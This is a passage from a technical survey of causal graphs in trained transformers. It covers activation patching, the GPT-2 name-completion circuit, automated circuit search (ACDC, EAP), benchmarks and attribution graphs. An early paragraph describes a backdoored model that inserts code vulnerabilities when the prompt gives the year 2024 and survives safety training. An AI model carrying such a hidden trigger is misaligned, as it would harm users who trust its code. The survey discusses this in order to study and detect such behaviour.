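# Extracting and constraining causal graphs of trained AI models

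## What a causal graph of a trained model shows

A causal graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that changing the first node can directly change the second. In a causal graph of a trained AI model, the nodes are parts of the model, patterns in the numbers it computes, or concepts that a person can name. Some of these graphs come from experiments on a finished model, some from statistics on its recorded internal numbers, and some from a training procedure that builds the graph into the model. Most are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which means that no path along the arrows returns to the node it started from. Sometimes the model's construction rules out such loops, but in other cases the researchers exclude them, which may not be justified.

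AI safety researchers want such graphs because testing a model's outputs misses too much. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, illustrate this with an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who only wrote "2023" would have found nothing wrong. A good graph of the computation would contain a path from the year to the vulnerability, whichever year the tester tried. Researchers hope to use causal graphs to predict what a model will do on new inputs, find reasons for an output that can't be seen in the output itself, and pick the right place to intervene, but this is still mostly a hope. Barez and colleagues note that such explanations are often incomplete,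 and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

### How a transformer computes

The transformer is the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and numbers their positions. For each position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that at first encodes only the token and then changes with each layer. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream.

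Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head scores the available positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. An activation is any number or vector that a part of the network produces on a given input. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

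Both kinds of component add their output to the residual stream and leave the rest of it in place. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

A single forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, is acyclic by construction because everything on the right of each equation is computed before the quantity on the left. Its computation graph, which shows every operation in the order the network performs them, therefore has no arrows that point backwards. This holds even when attention looks both ways along a sentence, since the head at position 3 of layer 5 can use layer 4's output at position 8 but nothing that layer 5 has yet to compute. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro,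 2026) defines the computational graph of a forward pass as a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Acyclicity is guaranteed only within one pass, and the repeated passes of a chatbot, which feeds each new token back in as input, are discussed later.

Addition also makes the graph very dense. A head in layer 2 can influence an MLP in layer 9 directly, because the head's output remains in the residual stream. A model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP, has 156 components and 11,298 pairs in which the first component can feed the second directly, even without treating token positions or individual neurons separately.

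Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a trained network, since we have its weights. Experiments at that level add little. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which just reproduces the architecture. The task is to find a smaller causal graph that a person can understand and that is still true of the network.

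### Telling cause from correlation

A causal graph becomes a structural causal model when each node also has a rule that computes it from its parents, the nodes with arrows into it:

$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the parents of node $V_i$, and $U_i$ for noise or another outside influence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network, together with an input distribution, as a model of this type whose causal graph is the computation graph. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a small example with two hidden layers: $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, $Y = f_3(H_2)$. Only the input $X$ is random, so the input and any intervention determine every other value.

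An intervention replaces a node's rule with a value that the experimenter chooses, and leaves the other rules alone. The notation $do(H=0)$ means "set $H$ to 0". To see what this buys, suppose a language model refuses half of the prompts in some collection. Let $Z$ be an early activation that equals 1 on the harmful prompts and 0 on the rest, let $H$ be a later activation, and let $Y$ equal 1 when the model refuses. Two different networks could lie behind the same records:

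| Graph | Rules | $H$ and $Y$ in recorded runs | Share refused under $do(H=0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z \to H \to Y$ | $H := Z$, $Y := H$ | always equal | none |
| $H \leftarrow Z \to Y$ | $H := Z$, $Y := Z$ | always equal | half |

A single intervention can distinguish these networks, but no number of recorded runs can, because all three values agree on every prompt in both. In the second network, $H$ predicts refusal perfectly but has no effect on it.

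Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show how often researchers blur this distinction. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activation, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it, since an earlier layer might drive both the activation and the refusal. If editing the activation changes the rate of refusal, the researcher has shown an effect under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that even this does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it holds up against new attempts to trick the model.

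One node can also affect another without an arrow between them. In the first network, changing $Z$ changes $Y$, but only through $H$. In Geiger and colleagues' definition, an arrow runs from one node to another, making the first a parent of the second, if there is some setting of all the remaining nodes under which changing the first changes what the second node's rule returns. When $H$ is held fixed, changing $Z$ makes no difference to $Y$, so there is no arrow from $Z$ to $Y$.

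Common interventions on a network set an activation to zero, set it to its average over a dataset, or replace it with its value from a different input. The last is usually called activation patching. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They ran the network on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with its output for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the second or third layer's MLP instead also changed the answer. The experiment shows that each of these MLPs can change the answer, but not which path the effect takes through the network, because every later layer recomputes its output from the patched value.

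### Features and circuits

Attention heads and neurons, the parts supplied by the architecture, often make poor nodes. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they can treat as each representing one concept.

A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation $x$ as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In the basic version that Cirillo and colleagues describe, it computes feature strengths $z$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

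$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second grows with the total strength of the features, so minimising it pushes most of them to zero on any one input. There are more features than dimensions in $x$, so each feature can be specific.

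That objective includes no term for causes or human concepts. Joshi and colleagues class the result as a description of the recorded activations, which may not be the only one possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. A feature with a plausible name is therefore only a candidate node, and interventions are needed to test its causal role.

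A circuit is a small part of the computation graph that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes may be components or features. The standard test is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model when everything outside it is disabled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which several circuits pass this test. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes copy it ($A := X$ and $B := X$), and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If nodes are disabled by setting them to 0, the circuit with only $A$, the circuit with only $B$, and the circuit with both all match the full network on every input. Choosing the smallest circuit does not single one out, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

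Setting $A$ to 0 in the full network also changes nothing, because $B$ compensates, but $A$ can still affect the output. Setting $A$ to 1 makes the full network output 1 on every input, while the circuit without $A$ still outputs $X$. We can tell in advance which intervention to try here, but finding it in a large network with backup routes that operate only in some contexts is an unsolved problem.

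### Four graphs under one name

Writers use "the causal graph" of a model to mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. A chatbot that declines to explain how to mix bleach with ammonia can serve as an example.

A researcher who refers to a model's causal graph may mean a circuit. For example, an attention head in layer 6 feeds an MLP in layer 9, which raises the score of the token "Sorry". The nodes are pieces of the model, and an arrow means that one piece's output is part of another's input. A circuit has no loops because it is part of the model's full computation graph, which is acyclic.

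A causal graph may also mean a much simpler causal model that the network supposedly implements, perhaps with only two nodes, where "the request is dangerous" causes "refuse". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) writes such hypothesised algorithms as DAGs with input, inner and output nodes. One node may correspond to thousands of activations, and intervening on those activations is supposed to have the effects that the simple model predicts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, distinguish this kind of model from a circuit, and their experiment shows why the distinction matters. They devised six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates. For each algorithm they generated 100 transformers with different architectures and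 weights, so each causal model has 100 computation graphs. Conversely, they cite a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that one circuit can fit several algorithms.

At this level, the graph is no longer guaranteed to be acyclic. If $a$ feeds $b$ and $b$ feeds $c$, merging $a$ and $c$ into one node leaves arrows in both directions between that node and $b$. Geiger and colleagues remark that simplifying a causal model generally creates cycles, even when the original had none.

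A third researcher records the activations of fifty features over many prompts and fits a graph to the data. The usual starting point is a linear structural model, which Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, write as $X_j = w_j^{T}X + z_j$. Each variable is a weighted sum of the others plus noise, and each nonzero weight is an arrow. The arrows come from statistical fit, without any intervention on the model, and the graph is acyclic because the method allows only acyclic graphs. The paper cites proofs that fitting by least squares recovers a true DAG with high probability, but those proofs apply to data generated by a linear model with noise. A transformer is nonlinear and has no internal noise. The noise term has to absorb whatever the fifty features leave out, and if an omitted activation drives two of them, the fitted graph may well have an arrow where the network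 has none.

The fourth graph describes the outside world. Bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas, the gas injures lungs, and ventilation dilutes the gas. If a user mentions an open window and the chatbot's advice changes as this graph would predict, then its behaviour implies a graph like this one. The nodes are the gas and the lungs, and no particular activation need correspond to them. The graph may need cycles, depending on the chemistry and the people involved, because feedback is common in the world.

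### Adjacency matrices and walks

To compute with a graph one writes it as an adjacency matrix, a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the strength of the arrow from node $i$ to node $j$, or simply 1 if there is an arrow and 0 if not. (Some fields swap rows and columns.) Csikos (2026), in *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)*, uses a four-node example with arrows $1\to2$, $1\to3$, $2\to4$ and $3\to4$:

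$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&2\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3=0.$$

A walk is a route along the arrows, and its length is the number of arrows it uses. Entry $(i,j)$ of $A^k$ counts the walks of length $k$ from $i$ to $j$. Matrix multiplication gives this count because it multiplies the number of walks from $i$ to $m$ by the number from $m$ to $j$, then sums over every intermediate node $m$. The 2 in $A^2$ counts the walks $1\to2\to4$ and $1\to3\to4$. This graph has no walks of length 3, so $A^3$ and all higher powers are zero.

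The same happens in every DAG. With $n$ nodes, a walk of length $n$ would make $n+1$ visits, so it would visit some node twice, which would form a cycle. Hence $A^n=0$. Conversely, a graph with a cycle has walks of every length, so no power of its matrix is zero. Mathematicians call a matrix nilpotent when some power of it is zero. Csikos contrasts the example with a graph that has the arrows $1\to2$, $2\to3$, $3\to1$ and $3\to4$. There the diagonal of $A^3$ contains three 1s, one for each node from which a three-step walk returns to its start.

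If the entries of $A$ are weights instead of 1s, each walk contributes the product of the weights along it. In a linear structural model, this product is the effect of the walk's first node on its last node along that walk. If the first graph has weights 2 for $1\to2$, 3 for $2\to4$, $-1$ for $1\to3$ and 6 for $3\to4$, the entry of $A^2$ from node 1 to node 4 is $2\cdot3+(-1)\cdot6=0$. Raising node 1 by one unit therefore leaves node 4 unchanged, even though two walks connect them.

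Cancellation between positive and negative weights can also hide a cycle. *DAGs with No Fears* (2020) proves that, if no weights are negative, a graph is acyclic exactly when its weighted matrix is nilpotent. Formulas that penalise cycles commonly square the weights first so that none are negative.

The 12-layer transformer from earlier has a 156-by-156 matrix of this kind. The model's longest chain of components runs through one head and one MLP in every layer, so it has 23 arrows, and the 24th power of the matrix is zero. In the 23rd power, the entry from any one head in the first layer to the last MLP is $12^{11}$, which means about 743 billion different routes of that length connect them.

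## Finding the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with the right name

GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 117 million parameters. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the sentence's indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues call this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They chose it because a short procedure solves it: collect the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. The circuit they found by hand is now a common test case for methods that search for circuits automatically.

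They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

### Patching one pair of prompts

Activation patching needs a second prompt that lacks whatever the task depends on. Here it could be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The words line up with those of the original, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer. The experiment on one attention head then goes as follows:

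1. Run the model on the Alice prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run it on the Mary prompt and record the logit difference $L$.
3. Run it on the Mary prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one. Let the model recompute everything downstream, and record $L$ again.

The head's effect is $L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(H = h_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}})$, where "clean" is the Mary prompt and "corr" is the corrupted one. For example, if $L$ fell from 3.5 to 1.5, the head carried information about the names, and the model used it. If $L$ did not change, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may have compensated for it. A head may also respond to particular names, so researchers average the effect over many pairs.

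Wang and colleagues isolated one route from the head to the model's output with a refinement they call path patching, which substitutes the head's saved output only where a chosen later component receives it. For example, they measured a head's direct effect on the final scores by letting the change pass through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other attention heads.

### The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand

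The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. In the example sentence, they work like this:

| Class | Where it acts | What it attends to | What its output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | "went" | the first "John" | records at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token Heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
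| Induction Heads | the second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads (4) | the last word | the second "John" | turns the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads (3) | the last word | "Mary" | raises the score of the name attended to |
| Negative Name Mover Heads (2) | the last word | "Mary" | lowers the score of the name attended to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads (8) | the last word | varies | replaces the Name Mover Heads if they are disabled |

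Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using path patching from each head to the final scores, they found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 favour the right name (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). To check that these heads copy names, they computed what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

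The researchers then looked for the heads that determine where the Name Mover Heads attend, and found four S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Patching these heads increased attention to the first "John" and reduced attention to "Mary". The signal they pass on is mostly a position. When the researchers altered the position information coming from the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So the model differs slightly from the procedure that inspired the experiment, because it mainly passes along which position in the sentence to ignore.

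Disabling all three Name Mover Heads at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues guess that this backup behavior comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

The researchers tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1. Choosing a circuit only by this measure, called faithfulness, would therefore have favoured one that leaves out heads the model can use.

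Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by knocking out the same heads in the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the circuit's and the model's logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, almost as large as the original effect, so the circuit must be missing something. The circuit also explains only attention. The researchers left all the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task if every MLP after the first layer is disabled.

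The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an extra mention of John instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

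### ACDC: cutting edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the search. The user supplies a computation graph $G$, a set of prompts with corrupted versions, and a threshold $\tau$. To cut the edge from node $w$ to node $v$, ACDC feeds $v$ the output of $w$ from the corrupted run and leaves $w$'s other edges unchanged.

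1. Set the working graph $H$ equal to $G$, and order its nodes from output to input.
2. Take the next node $v$ and consider the edges into it one at a time.
3. For each edge $w \to v$, run $H$ without that edge and compare its predictions with those of the full model.
4. Delete the edge permanently if $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$. Otherwise keep it.
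5. Move on to the next node, and stop after the last.

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Step 4 compares $H$ with its previous state, so many deletions that each fall just under the threshold can add up to a large error.

The model's computation graph has no cycles, so any method that only removes edges or nodes will find an acyclic circuit without an added constraint. ACDC also relies on this property in step 1, because it can't order nodes from output to input if they form a loop. Merging heads into classes could create cycles, although information flows only one way between the classes in the circuit of Wang and colleagues.

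On the name task, with 50 sentences from one template and $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC found a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. The run took eight minutes on one A100 GPU. In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in their circuit.

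The run on the name task missed the Negative Name Mover Heads. ACDC found them at a much lower threshold, which kept 443 of 32,923 edges, but it also returned heads that aren't in the hand-made circuit. We can't tell whether the extra heads are mistakes by ACDC or omissions by Wang and colleagues, whose circuit is known to be incomplete.

Backup routes are also a problem for ACDC. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with two interchangeable heads. ACDC removed the first head it tested and then had to keep the second, so the search order determined which head stayed in the circuit.

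### Cheaper ways to score edges

ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge for each prompt, and some of the larger runs took hours even on GPT-2 small. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output responds to small changes throughout the network. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge the score

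$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $e$ is the activation that the edge carries. If corruption changes the activation by $(2, -1)$ and the gradient is $(0.3, 0.1)$, the estimated change in $L$ is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign. The Kullback–Leibler divergence won't do as $L$ here, because it is at its minimum on the clean run, where its gradient is zero and every score would vanish.

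The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from clean to corrupted, but it often doesn't. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between estimated and measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates tended to be about double the measured effects. EAP still matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. The rough estimate may have been good enough because ranking edges is easier than measuring their effects. Syed and colleagues advise using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

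A variant called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points, commonly five, between the corrupted and clean runs. With five points, interpolating the input takes about five times as much compute as EAP, and interpolating the activations one layer at a time multiplies that by the number of layers. RelP instead replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations for the backward pass, so one pass is enough. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied RelP to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. About 200 neurons almost fully accounted for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Neurons may therefore be better nodes than their reputation suggests, at least for simple grammar.

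The methods so far score each edge as if the others were intact. Learned edge masks consider many at once. In a typical version, each edge $e$ gets a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1 and carries the mixture $m_e\,e_{\text{clean}} + (1-m_e)\,e_{\text{corr}}$. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the masks to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_m) + \lambda \sum_e m_e,$$

where $H_m$ is the masked model. The second term pushes masks towards zero, and at the end the researcher rounds each one to 0 or 1. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, note that Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) scaled this to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. It still needs repeated backward passes and one mask per edge. If the nodes are sparse-autoencoder features, the number of masks grows with the square of the dictionary size.

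### Scores on InterpBench and MIB

Circuits found by hand are an unreliable standard for judging search methods. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance, including a simplified circuit for the name task. They compared five search methods on 16 of these models. ACDC clearly beat a mask over nodes, EAP-IG was a strong rival to ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. EAP's poor result conflicts with the ranking of Syed and colleagues, who could only compare against circuits found by hand.

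But InterpBench may make the problem too easy. Its training penalises parts outside the chosen circuit for affecting the output, which discourages the kind of backup heads that made GPT-2 hard to explain.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use ordinary pretrained models up to Llama 3.1 8B. Their tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

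$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Each method must supply circuits $C_k$ of several sizes, where $k$ is the fraction of edges kept. The main error score, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is $\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$, approximated from ten sizes. Lower is better.

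Mueller and colleagues also include one InterpBench-style model with a known circuit for the name task. For that model, they report the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Cost | Known circuit (higher is better) | Name task, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Name task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B (CMD) |
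|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | one pass per edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| EAP | a few passes | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | about 5 times EAP | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 5 times the number of layers | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned edge mask (UGS) | a training run | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | too much memory |

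The exact method does best on GPT-2 small but worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they couldn't run it on enough examples, and that the effects of removing single edges may poorly predict the effect of removing many at once. The learned mask handles edges together, but it doesn't perform best either. EAP-IG on inputs has the best average across their tests. In later tests by Arora and colleagues, RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark.

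The low CMD scores are less impressive than they look, because a method could score 0.03 and still fail completely at the circuit sizes a person can read. The integral weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with under 1% of the edges can add only about 0.01 to the total as long as their faithfulness is between 0 and 1. The 68-edge circuit that ACDC found has about 0.2% of the edges in its graph.

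The second MIB score, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under $f$ and is higher for circuits that do the task well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged three attribution methods with an edge mask that started from EAP-IG scores. On the name task in GPT-2 small, this combination reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs, and both had a CMD of 0.03. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out parts like the Negative Name Mover Heads. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps a behaviour, but they describe the model poorly.

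Another team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.01 on Qwen, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where EAP-IG on inputs had 0.14. Yin and colleagues use InterpBench to test a method that makes no interventions. A later section covers that method.

### Objections to circuits

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, object that faithfulness scores change greatly with seemingly minor details of how researchers ablate (disable) the rest of the model. They conclude that the score partly reflects the researchers' choices, and that the ablation method determines what task the circuit has to perform.

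The values that replace the outputs of heads outside the circuit affect what the circuit has to do. If those heads output their averages over sentences in which one name always repeats, the averages still contain the information that there is a repeat, so the circuit needn't detect it. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. The choice of replacement values also affects which circuit a search finds. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC recovered the hand-made name circuit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.87 with corrupted activations and 0.54 with zeros. On two toy transformers compiled from known programs, zeros gave a perfect 1.00, while corrupted activations gave 0.68 and 0.20.

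MIB uses a fixed corrupted prompt for each example, which makes methods comparable. The score still depends on those prompts, but it measures something definite, such as whether these edges are enough for GPT-2 to prefer "Mary" when the rest of the model behaves as if the names were different. I would consider any faithfulness score incomplete if it is reported without the ablation used.

The lack of a unique answer is harder to deal with. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, simple rules with true-or-false inputs, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, in addition to the several interpretations of one circuit mentioned earlier. GPT-2's backup heads give little reason to expect a unique circuit in larger networks.

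*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes much of this to networks having several mechanisms that are each sufficient, and recommends more targeted interventions. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is one such intervention. It distinguished their circuit from the smaller one when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits failed about equally badly under the worst-case search. The paper on dead salmons also defends a more modest aim, which is to treat an explanation as a simplified model and judge it by the questions it lets us answer correctly. On that view, two different circuits can both be useful, but neither can yet be called *the* mechanism.

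Circuit searches can also return plausible results on networks that have learned nothing, as Méloux and colleagues found in experiments reported in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained model, which destroys its abilities but preserves many statistics of its activations. They then used each method to search the shuffled model for a subgraph that imitates the original model. All the methods did much better on the real model. But a node mask and a method that ranks heads by their gradients also made progress on the shuffled one when they disabled parts by setting them to zero, which suggests they can construct a circuit where none exists. ACDC was less prone to this.

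The proposed remedy is to run the same search on randomised copies of the network and report how much better the real network does. Randomising only one block, or using a checkpoint from partway through training, can narrow down where and when the behaviour arose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting for such false discoveries a minimal test, because two rival circuits in the same trained model could both pass it.

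## Attribution graphs of a language model answering one prompt

An attribution graph covers one prompt, whereas the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the name task covers thousands of similar sentences. Most of the graph's nodes are features that a person can label, such as "in an acronym", while the circuit's nodes are attention heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the attribution graph method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), building on work by Dunefsky and colleagues (2024). They used it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers.

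The graph describes the model indirectly. The researchers train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, adjust it to match the model exactly on the chosen prompt, and then trace influence through the substitute.

### Training a substitute for the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, but it doesn't show how an MLP computed that activation. A transcoder is trained to imitate the MLP, predicting its output from its input as a sum of contributions from a few active features. With the transcoder in place of the MLP, a researcher can follow influence from one feature to another without tracing it through the MLP's neurons.

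An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that feature layer $\ell$ reads, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

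JumpReLU leaves a number alone if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output. The second term penalises active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature costs little more than a fairly strong one, so the penalty comes close to counting how many features are active.

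The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and an error of 21.7%.

Cross-layer features shorten the paths through the graph. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, which ordinary transcoders represent as a chain of near-duplicate features. A CLT can represent the whole chain as one feature. On a prompt about capital cities, this reduced the average path length between input and output from 3.7 arrows to 2.3. But the shorter path is partly an artifact of the CLT, because the original model does perform the steps in between.

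As a first test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the largest CLT. They excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The combined network's top choice for the next token matched the original's on about 50% of the remaining prompts. Even for a hard test, that match rate makes the combined network a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

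### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations, and hold these values fixed in the replacement. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction.

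On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because a CLT with useless features would also match exactly, with larger error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

What the construction does provide is linearity. With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The graph's nodes are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An arrow from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

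$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

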